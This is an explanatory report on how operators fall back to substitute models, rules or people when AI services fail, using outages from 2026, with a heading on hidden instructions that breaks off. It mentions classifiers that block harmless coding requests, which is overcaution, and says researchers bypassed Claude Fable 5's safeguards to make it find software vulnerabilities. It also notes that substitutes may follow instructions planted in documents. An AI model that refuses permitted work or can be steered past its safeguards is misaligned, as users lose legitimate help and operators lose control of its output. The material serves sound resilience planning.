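# Fallback and degraded-mode operation of AI systems during incidents

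## What is a fallback, and what can an AI system fall back to?

A fallback is a switch from the AI system that normally does a job to a substitute that does it differently or less well. Operators fall back when the normal system fails, comes under attack, misbehaves or becomes unavailable. The substitute can be another AI model, a set of fixed rules, a simple controller or people, and sometimes the operator stops the service instead. Railways, airlines and power stations planned fallbacks long before AI. Planning them for AI systems is harder in one respect, because these systems often do open-ended work, such as reading a customer's letter, for which operators have no exact replacement.

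On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT went down within about eighty minutes of one another. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, OpenAI a routing error, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. It found no public confirmation of a common cause. Claude was back by 9:16 Pacific time, after almost three hours.

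Anthropic's customers could fall back to fewer models than the company offered, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 returned errors along with the newest models (Pulsetic, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939*, 2026). An early account, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now* (Ganti, 2026), reported that Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, and Google's Gemini still seemed to work. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), however, mentioned complaints about Gemini that Google had not confirmed. A customer who moved from Claude to ChatGPT at seven o'clock risked losing ChatGPT too at 7:43. The code editor Cursor, which passes some of its users' requests to Claude, had its own major incident lasting 2 hours and 14 minutes (Pingoru, *Cursor incident*, 2026). The University of Iowa advised its users to try again in a few moments and to use other tools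 for critical tasks, but switching tools is practical only for users who already know which ones can do those tasks.

Days like this are probably becoming more common, though the size of the increase is less certain. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a summary of data from the measurement firm Ookla, counts 51 high-disruption days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier. A day qualifies when a service receives more than ten times its median number of user reports. These reports are a rough measure of disruption. International Business Times Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* describes a morning when OpenAI's usage dashboards failed while its models kept working, yet more than 80% of the reports concerned ChatGPT. If Ookla used one median for the whole period, growth in the number of users would also have raised the later counts.

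### The terms

An online pharmacy might use a language model to pick out urgent customer messages, answer routine questions and issue refunds. Each of these tasks is a *function* with its own hazards. Missing a report of an overdose, for example, is a very different error from issuing a mistaken refund. The model is the *main system* for all three functions.

An *incident* is an event in which the main system fails, comes under attack, misbehaves or becomes unavailable, so that the operator must act. Public registers of AI incidents focus on harm. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), a monitor entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, counts the loss of access on 3 September as a direct harm to users. For planning a fallback, the operator's response matters more, because it can cause some of the harm.

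The *substitute* is whatever performs the function during the incident. If the pharmacy sends its messages through a keyword filter, it has made a *fallback*. If it sends them to an equivalent copy of the same system in another data centre, with no intended loss of quality, engineers call the switch a *failover*. Service can still suffer during a failover. OpenAI (2026) describes one from 23 July, when a maintenance error at an infrastructure provider cut traffic to and from one region. Engineers began moving traffic away about an hour after the errors started. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk requests meant to bring a site down) came on in further regions and dropped traffic there. Full recovery took until the afternoon.

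A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier version of its software, settings or model. Two days later, a new configuration at OpenAI stopped an internal service from fetching user data, and logins failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API. OpenAI (2026) reports that a rollback restored service by 2:50 a.m. At 4:24 a.m., an automated deployment put the bad configuration back because the block on it had failed due to a bug, and engineers had to roll back a second time.

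*Degraded mode* is the state in which a service keeps running with fewer functions or lower quality. The pharmacy is in degraded mode when it still sorts urgent messages but has switched refunds off. Degraded mode may last ten minutes or a month.

Two older engineering terms describe what a system does when a part of it breaks. A *fail-safe* design goes to a harmless state. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so if a hose splits, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. A *fail-operational* design keeps working through the failure. Aircraft need this because they cannot stop in mid-air, so some of their systems come in threes, with logic that compares the outputs and discards one that disagrees with the other two. An AI service may need either design, depending on the function. Refunds can fail safe, since the pharmacy can hold them all until tomorrow with little harm.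 Sorting urgent messages needs to be fail-operational, because if it stops, a message about an overdose could go unread.

A system's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which someone has shown it to be acceptable, covering inputs, load, duration, permissions and staffing. The pharmacy's keyword filter might be acceptable for up to 500 English messages an hour, for four hours, with a pharmacist reading any it doesn't recognise. The filter may still work well in the fifth hour or on messages in Spanish, but nobody has evidence that it will.

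### What can take over

The closest substitute for the main system is the same model at another host. Large cloud companies sell access to models made by other firms, so a customer can often get the same model from more than one provider. The model behaves the same way, so most earlier test results still apply. Stored conversations, connected tools and usage limits do not carry over, and the exact version may not either. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy writing after a Claude outage on 2 June, suggests this option to avoid the extra testing that a different model requires. It might also have helped on 3 September, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, although some models in those clouds may still have been unavailable.

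If the pharmacy switches to another provider's model, it can still handle free text but can no longer rely on the behaviour it tested. Instructions it tuned for one model may produce different results with another. Thoughtworks therefore calls for a standing set of tests for every model a company might switch to, but acknowledges that the added complexity won't be worthwhile for everyone. Switching also sends customers' data to a different company, which the pharmacy's contracts may not allow.

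A smaller or older model from the same maker usually lets the operator keep the same contract, interface and answer format. It is less capable and may treat difficult requests differently. Despite its separate name, it can also fail at the same time as the model it replaces, as Opus 4.6 did alongside its successors. A smaller model can generally serve more requests on the same hardware.

A stored answer needs no model. It may be a text that the pharmacy's staff approved in advance, or a saved copy of a reply the model once gave to the same question. Stored answers are fast and keep their exact wording, but they take no account of who is asking, and they go out of date. For example, "We are open until six" is wrong on a public holiday. A saved reply also repeats any mistake in the original.

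An AI system can fall back to fixed rules, which can handle some new input. Thoughtworks gives the example of a search feature that goes back to plain keyword matching when the language model is down and shows a notice that the advanced features are offline. Rules are predictable, and a person can read them all beforehand, but they miss cases their writer did not foresee. For example, a filter that looks for the word "overdose" will miss "I think I took my tablets twice".

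People who take over from an AI system can use judgement and do things outside the script, such as telephoning the customer, but they work more slowly and handle fewer cases. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, points out that waiting times jump when the bots that sort customer-support requests stop working. It also warns that a team whose output halves without its coding assistant may have gaps in its documentation and training, so people may lack some of the knowledge they need to take over.

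The last option is to stop the system completely. This prevents further wrong output, but the function is lost, along with everything downstream that depends on it. For a driverless taxi, stopping means entering what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually at a standstill. The pharmacy would show customers a page asking them to telephone.

An operator can use different fallbacks for different parts of a service. The pharmacy could use rules and a pharmacist for urgent messages, use stored answers for routine questions, and stop processing refunds.

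### What sets off the switch

The same substitute can be a good choice for one kind of incident and useless for another, so the operator has to know at least roughly what has gone wrong.

In a plain *outage*, the model itself is sound but the machines or networks around it fail. A fallback is more likely to keep working if it shares little with the main system. When one cause disables both, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. On 25 July, a customer who switched to a smaller OpenAI model would probably have met the same login error. Sharing between companies is harder to see. Anthropic leases computing capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), so two of a customer's suppliers may depend on the same building. It remains unconfirmed whether problems in Memphis took Claude down on 3 September.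 Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot assess the risk of a repeat while the providers leave the cause unclear.

An *overload* is different because the excess load moves to the substitute. Suppose three copies of a service each run at 70% of capacity and one drops out. The other two would each have to run at 105%. Clients then retry the requests that fail, which adds more load. Something similar happened on 19 July 2026, when maintenance removed one copy of a database behind OpenAI's identity service and the remaining capacity in the region could not carry the full load (OpenAI, 2026). Slow database requests made the caches less effective, which put more load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic, and protective controls rejected requests until engineers redirected traffic by hand.

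A surge of users can also move from one company's service to another. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that people leaving ChatGPT over a defence contract may help explain a Claude outage. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's problems on 3 September to the routing error, though some users on X suspected an influx of people who had lost access to Claude and Grok. The risk remains that a substitute chosen by thousands of other customers will be busiest when they all need it.

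After a *security breach*, the operator cannot assume that anything within the attacker's reach is clean. An older version of the system may contain the same hole or lack a later repair. It may also use the same passwords and read from the same database, which the attacker may have altered. Rolling back helps only if the engineers know when the intrusion began and restore a version from before then. Worse, someone who knows that a service falls back to a less guarded model has a reason to knock out the main one, much as attackers on encryption force two computers to agree on an old, weak method. A good substitute after a breach is one the intruder could not have touched, even if it is much cruder.

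*Misbehaviour* of the model is harder to notice than an outage because the service stays up and answers arrive on time, even though some are wrong or harmful. Thoughtworks observes that ordinary monitoring, which tracks uptime and delay, often misses this. Failover to an equivalent copy doesn't help, because the copy has the same fault. An older model may have it too, if the fault comes from training data or methods that both versions share. Since the model keeps running until somebody notices the problem, there may be hours of bad output to find and correct.

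With *blocked requests*, the service as a whole is healthy and only some requests fail. Many providers run a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them or send them to another model. The fallback then happens request by request, and the substitute receives only the requests that looked dangerous, including harmless ones that the classifier misjudged. A fault can also block requests. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 a component that enforces its usage limits broke down, and valid requests to Codex, its coding tool, came back with the standard code for "too many requests". Engineers say that such a check *fails closed*, meaning that it refuses everything when it breaks (a check that *fails open* lets everything through). The code was also misleading, because customers' software usually responds to it by waiting and trying again, when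 switching to a fallback may have been better.

*Withdrawal* of the model by its maker or by a government, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, may leave the customer with no repair to wait for. A substitute that would be tolerable for an afternoon may have to serve for months. The customer may also be unable to return to the old version, either because it is forbidden or because the maker no longer runs it. If the reason for the withdrawal also applies to the maker's other models, those may be withdrawn too. However, a withdrawal can come with notice, which gives the customer time to test an alternative.

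An operator therefore has three questions to settle, preferably before anything breaks. The first is when switching to the fallback creates harms that the main system did not. The pharmacy's filter, for instance, may lose a message about a double dose that the model would have put at the top of the queue. The second is which functions a given substitute is fit for, and within what operating envelope. The same filter could be adequate for routing questions about delivery and unfit for anything medical. The third is what evidence the operator should have to produce before the substitute may run at all. Producing this evidence is called *qualification*, and showing that the substitute switches on and returns an answer is only a small part of it.

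## When is running in a degraded mode worse than stopping?

When its main model fails, a pharmacy can let a keyword filter pick out urgent messages, or it can close the message service and ask customers to telephone. Either choice can harm customers, because some people won't telephone, and the filter will miss some urgent messages and bury others among false alarms. To choose, the pharmacy has to compare the harm from each option over the likely length of the incident.

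Let *S* be the harm per hour while the substitute runs, *N* the harm per hour while nothing performs the function, *T* the length of the incident in hours, and *C* the one-off cost of switching to the substitute and back. Running the substitute is worse than stopping when

*S* × *T* + *C* > *N* × *T*

If *S* is at least as large as *N*, the substitute is worse than stopping however long the incident lasts. If *S* is smaller, the substitute is worse only in incidents shorter than *C* ÷ (*N* − *S*) hours. *C* covers the requests lost in the changeover, the staff's time, and any mistakes they make when switching back. Suppose stopping does ten units of harm an hour, the substitute does four, and switching does twelve in total. The two options do equal harm in a two-hour incident, so in a 20-minute outage the operator would do better to wait.

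The hourly figures can change during an incident. A day's delay in a refund hardly harms customers, but a month's delay does, so *N* for refunds starts near zero and rises.

Stopping can be the better choice even when it causes major disruption. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide because unreliable information was reaching its air traffic controllers. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Continuing to operate risked something worse than stranded passengers, because a controller working from wrong data could let two aircraft collide.

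*S* is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. It is the number of requests per hour, times the share that the substitute gets wrong, times the harm of each error, added up over the different kinds of error. The error rate has to be the rate during an incident, which ordinary tests do not measure. A 5% error rate in testing could become 15% during an incident, because engineers usually test a substitute on last month's messages, over a healthy network, with all its databases attached. During an incident, the substitute may have lost the database that lists each customer's medicines, or it may be getting twice the normal traffic. If a safety classifier is sending it requests, few of them will resemble the average request. If an attacker caused the incident, some of the messages may be written to exploit the substitute.

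### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital receives 1,000 patient messages a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and 20 of them are urgent. Its main model flags messages that look urgent. Nurses can read 150 messages a day, and they read the flagged ones in order of arrival. An urgent message that no nurse reads that day counts as missed.

The main model finds 97% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it fails, the hospital can use a small model that finds 90% and wrongly flags 8%, or keyword rules that find 99% and wrongly flag 40%. The hospital can also stop sorting and send every message to the nurses.

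| | Urgent messages left unflagged per day | Messages sent to nurses per day | Hours until the nurses' 150 readings run out | Urgent messages missed in a full day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.6 | 68 | never | 0.6 |
| Small model | 2 | 96 | never | 2 |
| Keyword rules | 0.2 | 412 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| No sorting | 0 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 17 |

The rules find more urgent messages than even the main model does, but they also flag 392 harmless ones. At about 17 flags an hour, the nurses reach their daily reading limit after roughly 8.7 hours, and every urgent message after that goes unread.

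The best choice therefore depends on how long the incident lasts. In a three-hour outage the hospital should stop sorting, because the nurses can read everything and miss nothing. For incidents between about 3.6 and 9.6 hours, the rules lead to the fewest missed messages. In longer incidents the small model is best, even though it overlooks ten times as many urgent messages as the rules do.

These limits are generous because they let the nurses spend the whole day's reading capacity on the incident. The main model will flag nearly three messages an hour for the rest of the day. If the nurses also have to read those, the rules can run for only about 5.7 hours, and sending everything unsorted is safe for only about 2.1 hours.

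The hospital also won't know at the start how long the incident will last. It can't run the rules until the nurses are exhausted and then switch to the small model, because nobody would be left to read the small model's flags. For the reading time to last a full day, it would have to switch after about four hours. It would then miss about 1.7 urgent messages, slightly fewer than with the small model alone.

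These conclusions change if the incident makes the substitutes worse. If the small model found only 60% of urgent messages during the incident, it would miss eight a day, and the rules would be the better choice for up to 14 hours. If the number of messages doubled, the rules would use up the nurses' reading capacity in under four and a half hours. Nurses who had not sorted raw messages for a year might also read fewer than 150. With only 20 urgent messages a day, the hospital would need a long test to tell a model that finds 90% of them from one that finds 80%.

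### Amazon's case against fallback

The hospital's substitutes at least do what their designers intended. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), raises the more basic objection that fallbacks often fail in ways nobody foresaw. His AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses them in systems that run across many machines.

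His main complaint is that fallback code hardly ever runs. He gives the example of a program that requests memory and, if the request fails, tries a second, slower method. A tester can force the first request to fail, but on a real machine it usually fails because memory has run out, and the test doesn't reproduce everything else that goes wrong at the same time. Years may pass before the second method runs outside a test, and by then the developers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. When it does run, it also slows the program for a customer whose machine was already struggling.

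Gabrielson's real case dates from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show up-to-date shipping speeds for every product, using data from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't handle the website's traffic, so engineers put a cache (a store of recent answers) on each web server. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole site went down because the web servers were stuck waiting for the database. Amazon's warehouses also stopped worldwide, because they relied on the same database.

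Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds. Gabrielson points out that the design made no sense even in theory, since the engineers had added the cache because the database could not handle the load. A test on one server would not have exposed the problem, because one server's queries were too few to overload the database.

The comparison of harms should therefore also count, against the fallback, the chance that it spreads the failure multiplied by the harm of the wider failure. If losing the whole shop is a thousand times as bad as losing the shipping speeds, a fallback with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down the shop isn't worth having, even if it otherwise works perfectly.

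Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to let whoever made the request handle the error. It also sends data out before it is needed. For example, AWS gives its customers' virtual machines login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a brief failure to deliver new ones does no damage. If a second method is essential, Gabrielson wants both methods to run all the time and the service to choose at random between their answers. He calls this failover, because both methods are in regular use.

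An operator that rents its AI model can't follow all of this advice. The hospital can't make another company's model more reliable, and if it passes an error back to the caller, the error reaches a patient. If the hospital sent a random 5% of its messages through the small model every day for practice, it would miss about 25 more urgent messages a year. It could instead run the small model alongside the main one and only record its answers, which is safer but doesn't test the switch between models.

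Gabrielson's evidence is also limited, because he describes only one outage in detail and doesn't count the fallbacks that worked without anyone noticing. Still, he explains how any substitute that relies on a shared component can overload it, however often that happens at Amazon.

### How a substitute's traffic can keep a system down

An overloaded system may also stay down after the original fault has gone. Brooker (2021), who also works at AWS, describes how this happens. A short failure or a burst of traffic makes requests queue until users' software times out. The servers still process the abandoned requests, so they are busy producing answers that nobody will receive. New requests wait behind these and time out too. This can continue indefinitely unless someone intervenes.

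Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload often triggers retries, which then add to the overload. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally gets 90. A brief burst pushes it over its limit, requests begin to fail, and each user's software tries three times. The usual 90 requests a second become 270, so the service stays overloaded after the burst has passed.

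A badly placed fallback has a similar effect. Software often sends each request to the main model first and calls the substitute only after that request times out. The main model's load never drops, so it cannot recover, and every user waits for the timeout. If the substitute uses the same processors or database, it also competes with the main model for them. Engineers can reduce this with a *circuit breaker*, which stops calling a failing service for a while and then lets a few requests through to test it. Brooker writes that circuit breakers will "maybe" solve the problem, depending on what the problem is.

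Even a switch to equivalent machines can spread a failure this way. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, a routine failover of its Teams service sent extra traffic through gateway servers that had carried an undetected software defect since July. About 14% of the servers' capacity was already unavailable for another reason. As servers stopped responding, traffic moved to the remaining ones, until more than 80% were unresponsive (IBTimes UK takes these figures from Microsoft's preliminary report). The outage disrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot, and full recovery took more than 24 hours.

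### Degraded states tested in advance

*HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Microsoft, concludes that the trouble with degraded modes comes mostly from a lack of design. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, can't buy enough spare capacity to handle every surge, so it sometimes has to run in a degraded mode. The paper describes an incident in which each part of Bing protected itself but the product still suffered. A new feature had increased the number of calls to a model that several services shared. When a burst of under ten minutes hit one data centre, the shared service stayed up by cutting back its own work, but the services that relied on it kept calling. Bing's main measure of relevance fell by 1.11 points, and the share of repeated searches that returned identical results dropped from about 90% to 63%. Recovery took more than four hours.

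HiLO, short for High Load Optimizer, replaces these separate decisions with one. Each service reports its load as a single number. Every two minutes, HiLO combines these numbers to select one of six states for the whole product, from normal operation to the most severe cutback. Each state fixes in advance what every participating service does, such as how many documents a ranking model reads or how long stored answers remain valid. A team can test all six states, whereas ten services with four independent settings each would have over a million combinations, too many to test.

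To test a degraded state, each service's owners first estimate how much capacity a cutback would free and how much it would reduce quality, then check the estimates by experiment. They agree with the teams that call their service on which side should cut back. Engineers then try the complete state on test traffic or a copy of real traffic, followed by 0.5% of users for one to three days, then 1% and 5%. If a state hurts users more than the targets allow, they adjust it or drop it.

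In January 2026, HiLO handled nine traffic surges, the largest at 2.38 times the normal peak. Relevance fell by at most 0.425 points, within the limit of 0.5, and every data centre stayed available more than 99.95% of the time. Later, Microsoft took a large US data centre offline for over 30 hours, and two others absorbed its traffic. Relevance then fell by at most 0.38 points.

It is less clear how much of this is due to HiLO. In tests at two data centres under about twice the normal peak load, relevance fell by only 0.05 and 0.02 points without HiLO, and not at all with it. Fewer searches came back empty with HiLO, which is better evidence in its favour. Risvik and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, also contrast the 1.11-point drop with a later overload that cost 0.14 points, but the two events happened under different conditions.

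Their figures show a wide range of options between full service and none. Bing can cut calls to one expensive ranking model by about 13% with almost no loss of relevance, but skipping the model altogether lowers relevance by far more than the 0.5-point limit. For Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search feature, the milder states move the tab to a less prominent place and switch off extra suggestions, and the last state hides the tab completely. Stopping is thus one of the prepared states, and the engineers decided in advance how heavy the load must be before they use it.

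HiLO also avoids the disuse that Gabrielson objects to; he accepts fallbacks that engineers exercise as often as possible. HiLO handled 25 events in January alone, including 16 planned tests, so its degraded states get regular use. A hospital whose model fails twice a year would need scheduled tests for most of that use.

But his warning that fallbacks hide faults came true. In one case, a shortage of capacity for a model pushed several data centres into degraded states every day for more than two weeks. Relevance and error rates stayed within limits, so the shortage looked less serious than it was. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long Bing degrades, and treats unusual degradation as an incident in itself.

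The main quality measure did not capture all the losses. In the two mildest degraded states, the rate of very fresh results fell by 11–15%, and mobile users in the first state had to reword their searches 3.5% more often. Preparing the states often took weeks to months of work across teams, and one complicated service needed three months of analysis.

HiLO responds to load, so it would not detect a model that answers quickly but wrongly. The harm it manages is also mild, since slightly worse search results delay the user by only a few seconds. Microsoft can measure that on a small share of users without much risk. A hospital could not run the same experiment with messages about chest pain, but it could still copy the method of writing down a few complete states, including a full stop, and testing each one on old messages.

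### One cause, two failures

A substitute doesn't help if it fails together with the main system, because the operator does the work of switching and the function stops anyway. Suppose a main model and its substitute are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If one in ten of the main model's failures also takes out the substitute, that shared cause alone will keep both down for nearly nine hours a year.

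The outages of 3 September 2026 may have been a common-cause failure, at least in part. Engadget, citing the two companies' status pages, reports that Grok and Claude both began failing at around 6:30 a.m. Pacific time. After the Memphis outage, SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them, but Anthropic was certainly a partner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rent of $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre, and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that the lease covers all of its capacity.

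Grok and Claude likely failed from a shared cause, given the matching start times and the lease. This isn't certain, because Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and has never said which of its facilities failed. ChatGPT is harder to connect to Memphis, because OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour later.

A customer that must choose a substitute before that question is settled can ask each supplier which data centres serve its requests and what happens if one of them fails.

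Investigators established the cause of Britain's air traffic failure of 28 August 2023. That morning, the flight plan for a Los Angeles to Paris flight reached the software that NATS, the national air traffic service, uses to prepare flight data for its controllers. The route contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL, one at Deauville in France and the other at Devils Lake in North Dakota. When identifying which part of the route crossed British airspace, the software matched the wrong DVL and produced a result that made no sense. Its designers had programmed it to stop in such a case, so that controllers would never receive corrupt data. The backup took over, processed the same flight plan and stopped for the same reason, all within about 20 seconds.

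Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was so slow that NATS restricted the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The backup would have helped with a hardware failure, but not with this fault, because it ran the same software on the same input. An AI service has the same weakness if it replaces a model with a closely related one, since a message that makes the first fail may well make the second fail too. Keyword rules or a person would process the message differently and so have a better chance of handling it.

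The designers were right to keep doubtful data away from controllers, but they should not have let one flight plan that the software could not process stop it from processing all the others. If the software had set that plan aside for a person to check, NATS would have had one flight to deal with by hand.

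## What changes when a smaller or different language model takes over?

A substitute model may start on time, have enough capacity and answer every request, yet do the job differently from the main model. It may get more hard questions wrong, follow an instruction hidden in a document, or refuse work that the main model accepted.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order left every customer of one model looking for a substitute on the same evening. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that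 the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening. He got a normal reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and, at 6:59, an error with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A person could follow those instructions, but a program would recognize only the standard "not found" code and would not switch models unless somebody had already written a rule for doing so.

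Anthropic has not published figures on where its customers went or how their work suffered. Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several organisations that had compared the two models before the suspension. Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests. On Agents' Last Exam, which sets long, multi-step tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Customers who switched to Opus 4.8 would therefore have lost little on ordinary questions, but could have lost nearly a third of their successful long tasks.

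The disruption was probably milder than these figures suggest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few customers can have rebuilt a service around it, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. If a maker had to withdraw a model after a year of use, its customers would have much more to rebuild and retest.

Fable 5 also behaved a little differently when it came back on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and it flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to repeat some of those tests before switching back.

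### What an average score hides

The 3.5% gap and the loss of nearly a third come from the same two models. A model's average score weights its accuracy on each kind of task by how common that kind is in the test. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages at a pharmacy are easy, and the main model and its substitute both get 99% of those right. On the five hard ones, the main model gets 80% right and the substitute 40%. Their averages are 98.05% and 96.05%, which look close, but the substitute makes three times as many mistakes on the hard messages. If those are the messages about overdoses, the average is a poor measure of the harm.

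Small differences in accuracy between models matter more on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 61% of such tasks, whereas a model that gets 97% right will finish about 22%. This may partly explain why Opus 4.8 falls much further behind on Agents' Last Exam, where the model has to use tools and act on the results, than on tests made up largely of single questions.

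An average score can also hide refusals. Fable 5's classifiers blocked nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI asked. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A biology laboratory that chose a substitute by its overall score would not have seen this drop.

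Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists a capability index of 169.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 167.93 for the faster and cheaper Sonnet 5.5. Despite the close scores, Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks, and Anthropic rates it well below Opus 5.5 at the expert biological work used to test for weapons risk. An operator would learn more from separate scores on the hardest and most dangerous requests in its own service than from the overall index.

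### More wrong answers, hardly any more silence

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that operators cannot count on a weaker model to decline questions it cannot answer. The experiment used a *cascade*, in which a small model answers first and software passes the harder requests to a larger one. The small model had 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and the larger had 2 billion. Each run used 1,319 questions from a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

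The study compared five policies for deciding when to call the larger model. One never called it. Another called it whenever the small model's confidence score was low, and a third paid for a check of the small model's answer before deciding. A fourth also kept track of the remaining budget. The fifth used a router trained on earlier questions to predict when the larger model would be worth its cost. In normal conditions, scores ranged from 0.5823 for the small model alone to 0.7195 for the trained router.

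Hu and colleagues then made the larger model unavailable. The best score among the five policies fell to 0.6648, a loss of about 55 right answers per thousand questions. The system still answered more than 99% of the questions under every policy, so most of the lost right answers became wrong answers rather than blanks.

The outage barely affected the number of replies, but an operator counting failed calls to the larger model would have noticed it at once, provided the software recorded those calls. Under some policies, around 60% of requests recorded a failed attempt to use a service or a budget limit, compared with about 1% in normal conditions. When the researchers removed failure events from the records, summaries of the final answers and path lengths revealed none of the deletions.

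A complete outage would probably have lowered scores further. With the larger model unavailable, every policy should return the small model's answer and score 0.5823. The best policy stayed about eight points above that, so some requests in this test probably still reached the larger model. In a separate test on 128 questions, two cascades each answered 41 correctly with the larger model and 27 without it, the same number as the small model alone. During the outage, they tried to send 89 of the questions to the larger model and returned the small model's answer each time.

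Both models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and school mathematics has a single right answer that software can check, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what to expect in a hospital or a bank. However, the failure would probably be hidden in the same way in other services, because many of them also return whatever answer is available when the better model does not respond.

A different rule would need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An operator can then set a threshold and send any answer below it to a person. But a threshold that works for one model may let through too many wrong answers from another, and some confidence scores measure the wrong thing. In the 128-question test, the score depended only on whether the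 answer was in the expected format. Hu and colleagues had people label a further set of answers as right or wrong. A format check accepted 93 of these answers, 31 of them wrong, while a content check accepted 108, 14 of them wrong.

An older substitute can be more cautious than the model it replaces. Anthropic asked its models factual questions without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong, so it must have declined fewer. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its system card (a document describing a model's test results) for Claude Opus 5, which is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims. A pharmacy might reasonably prefer the older model for questions about medicines, because a customer who is told "I don't know" will go to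 a pharmacist instead of relying on a confident wrong dose.

### Instructions, formats and length

Anthropic's tests on political questions suggest how differently two models can respond to added instructions. With no added instructions, Sonnet 5 acknowledged other points of view 45.7% of the time and Sonnet 5.5 did so 41.4% of the time. In Anthropic's own app, where standing instructions ask for even-handedness, the figures were 52.9% and 60.2%. Sonnet 5 rose by about 7 points and Sonnet 5.5 by about 19, which reversed their order. Some of this difference could come from the instructions themselves, if Anthropic changed them between the two models.

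These two models come from the same company and are one generation apart, so switching to another company's model could have at least as large an effect. That effect could also be an improvement.

Software that reads a model's answers can also fail because a correct answer is in the wrong format. In the 128-question test, Hu and colleagues accepted an answer only if the model marked it in a set way and it matched the stored answer character for character, and the small model scored 21%. In the larger test, the scoring software tidied up each answer before comparing it, and the small model scored 58%. The questions and the generated answers differed between the tests, so format explains only part of the gap. But a billing program that expects "12" may reject "12.00", and the operator will then see a failed request even though the model's answer was right.

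Length limits can also cause problems. A model reads text in pieces called *tokens*, often parts of words, and can take in only so many at once. Models divide text differently. A newsletter from Claude Marketplaces reports that the method Anthropic introduced around Opus 4.7 produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. The newsletter is a weak source for the exact figure, but an operator can easily check it by counting the tokens in its own documents. If the figure is right, a case file of 160,000 tokens under the old method becomes about 208,000 under the new one, too long for a substitute that accepts 200,000. The substitute may then reject the file, or the operator's software may cut the oldest part to make it fit, which in a medical conversation could remove the patient's mention of an allergy.

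### Instructions hidden in documents

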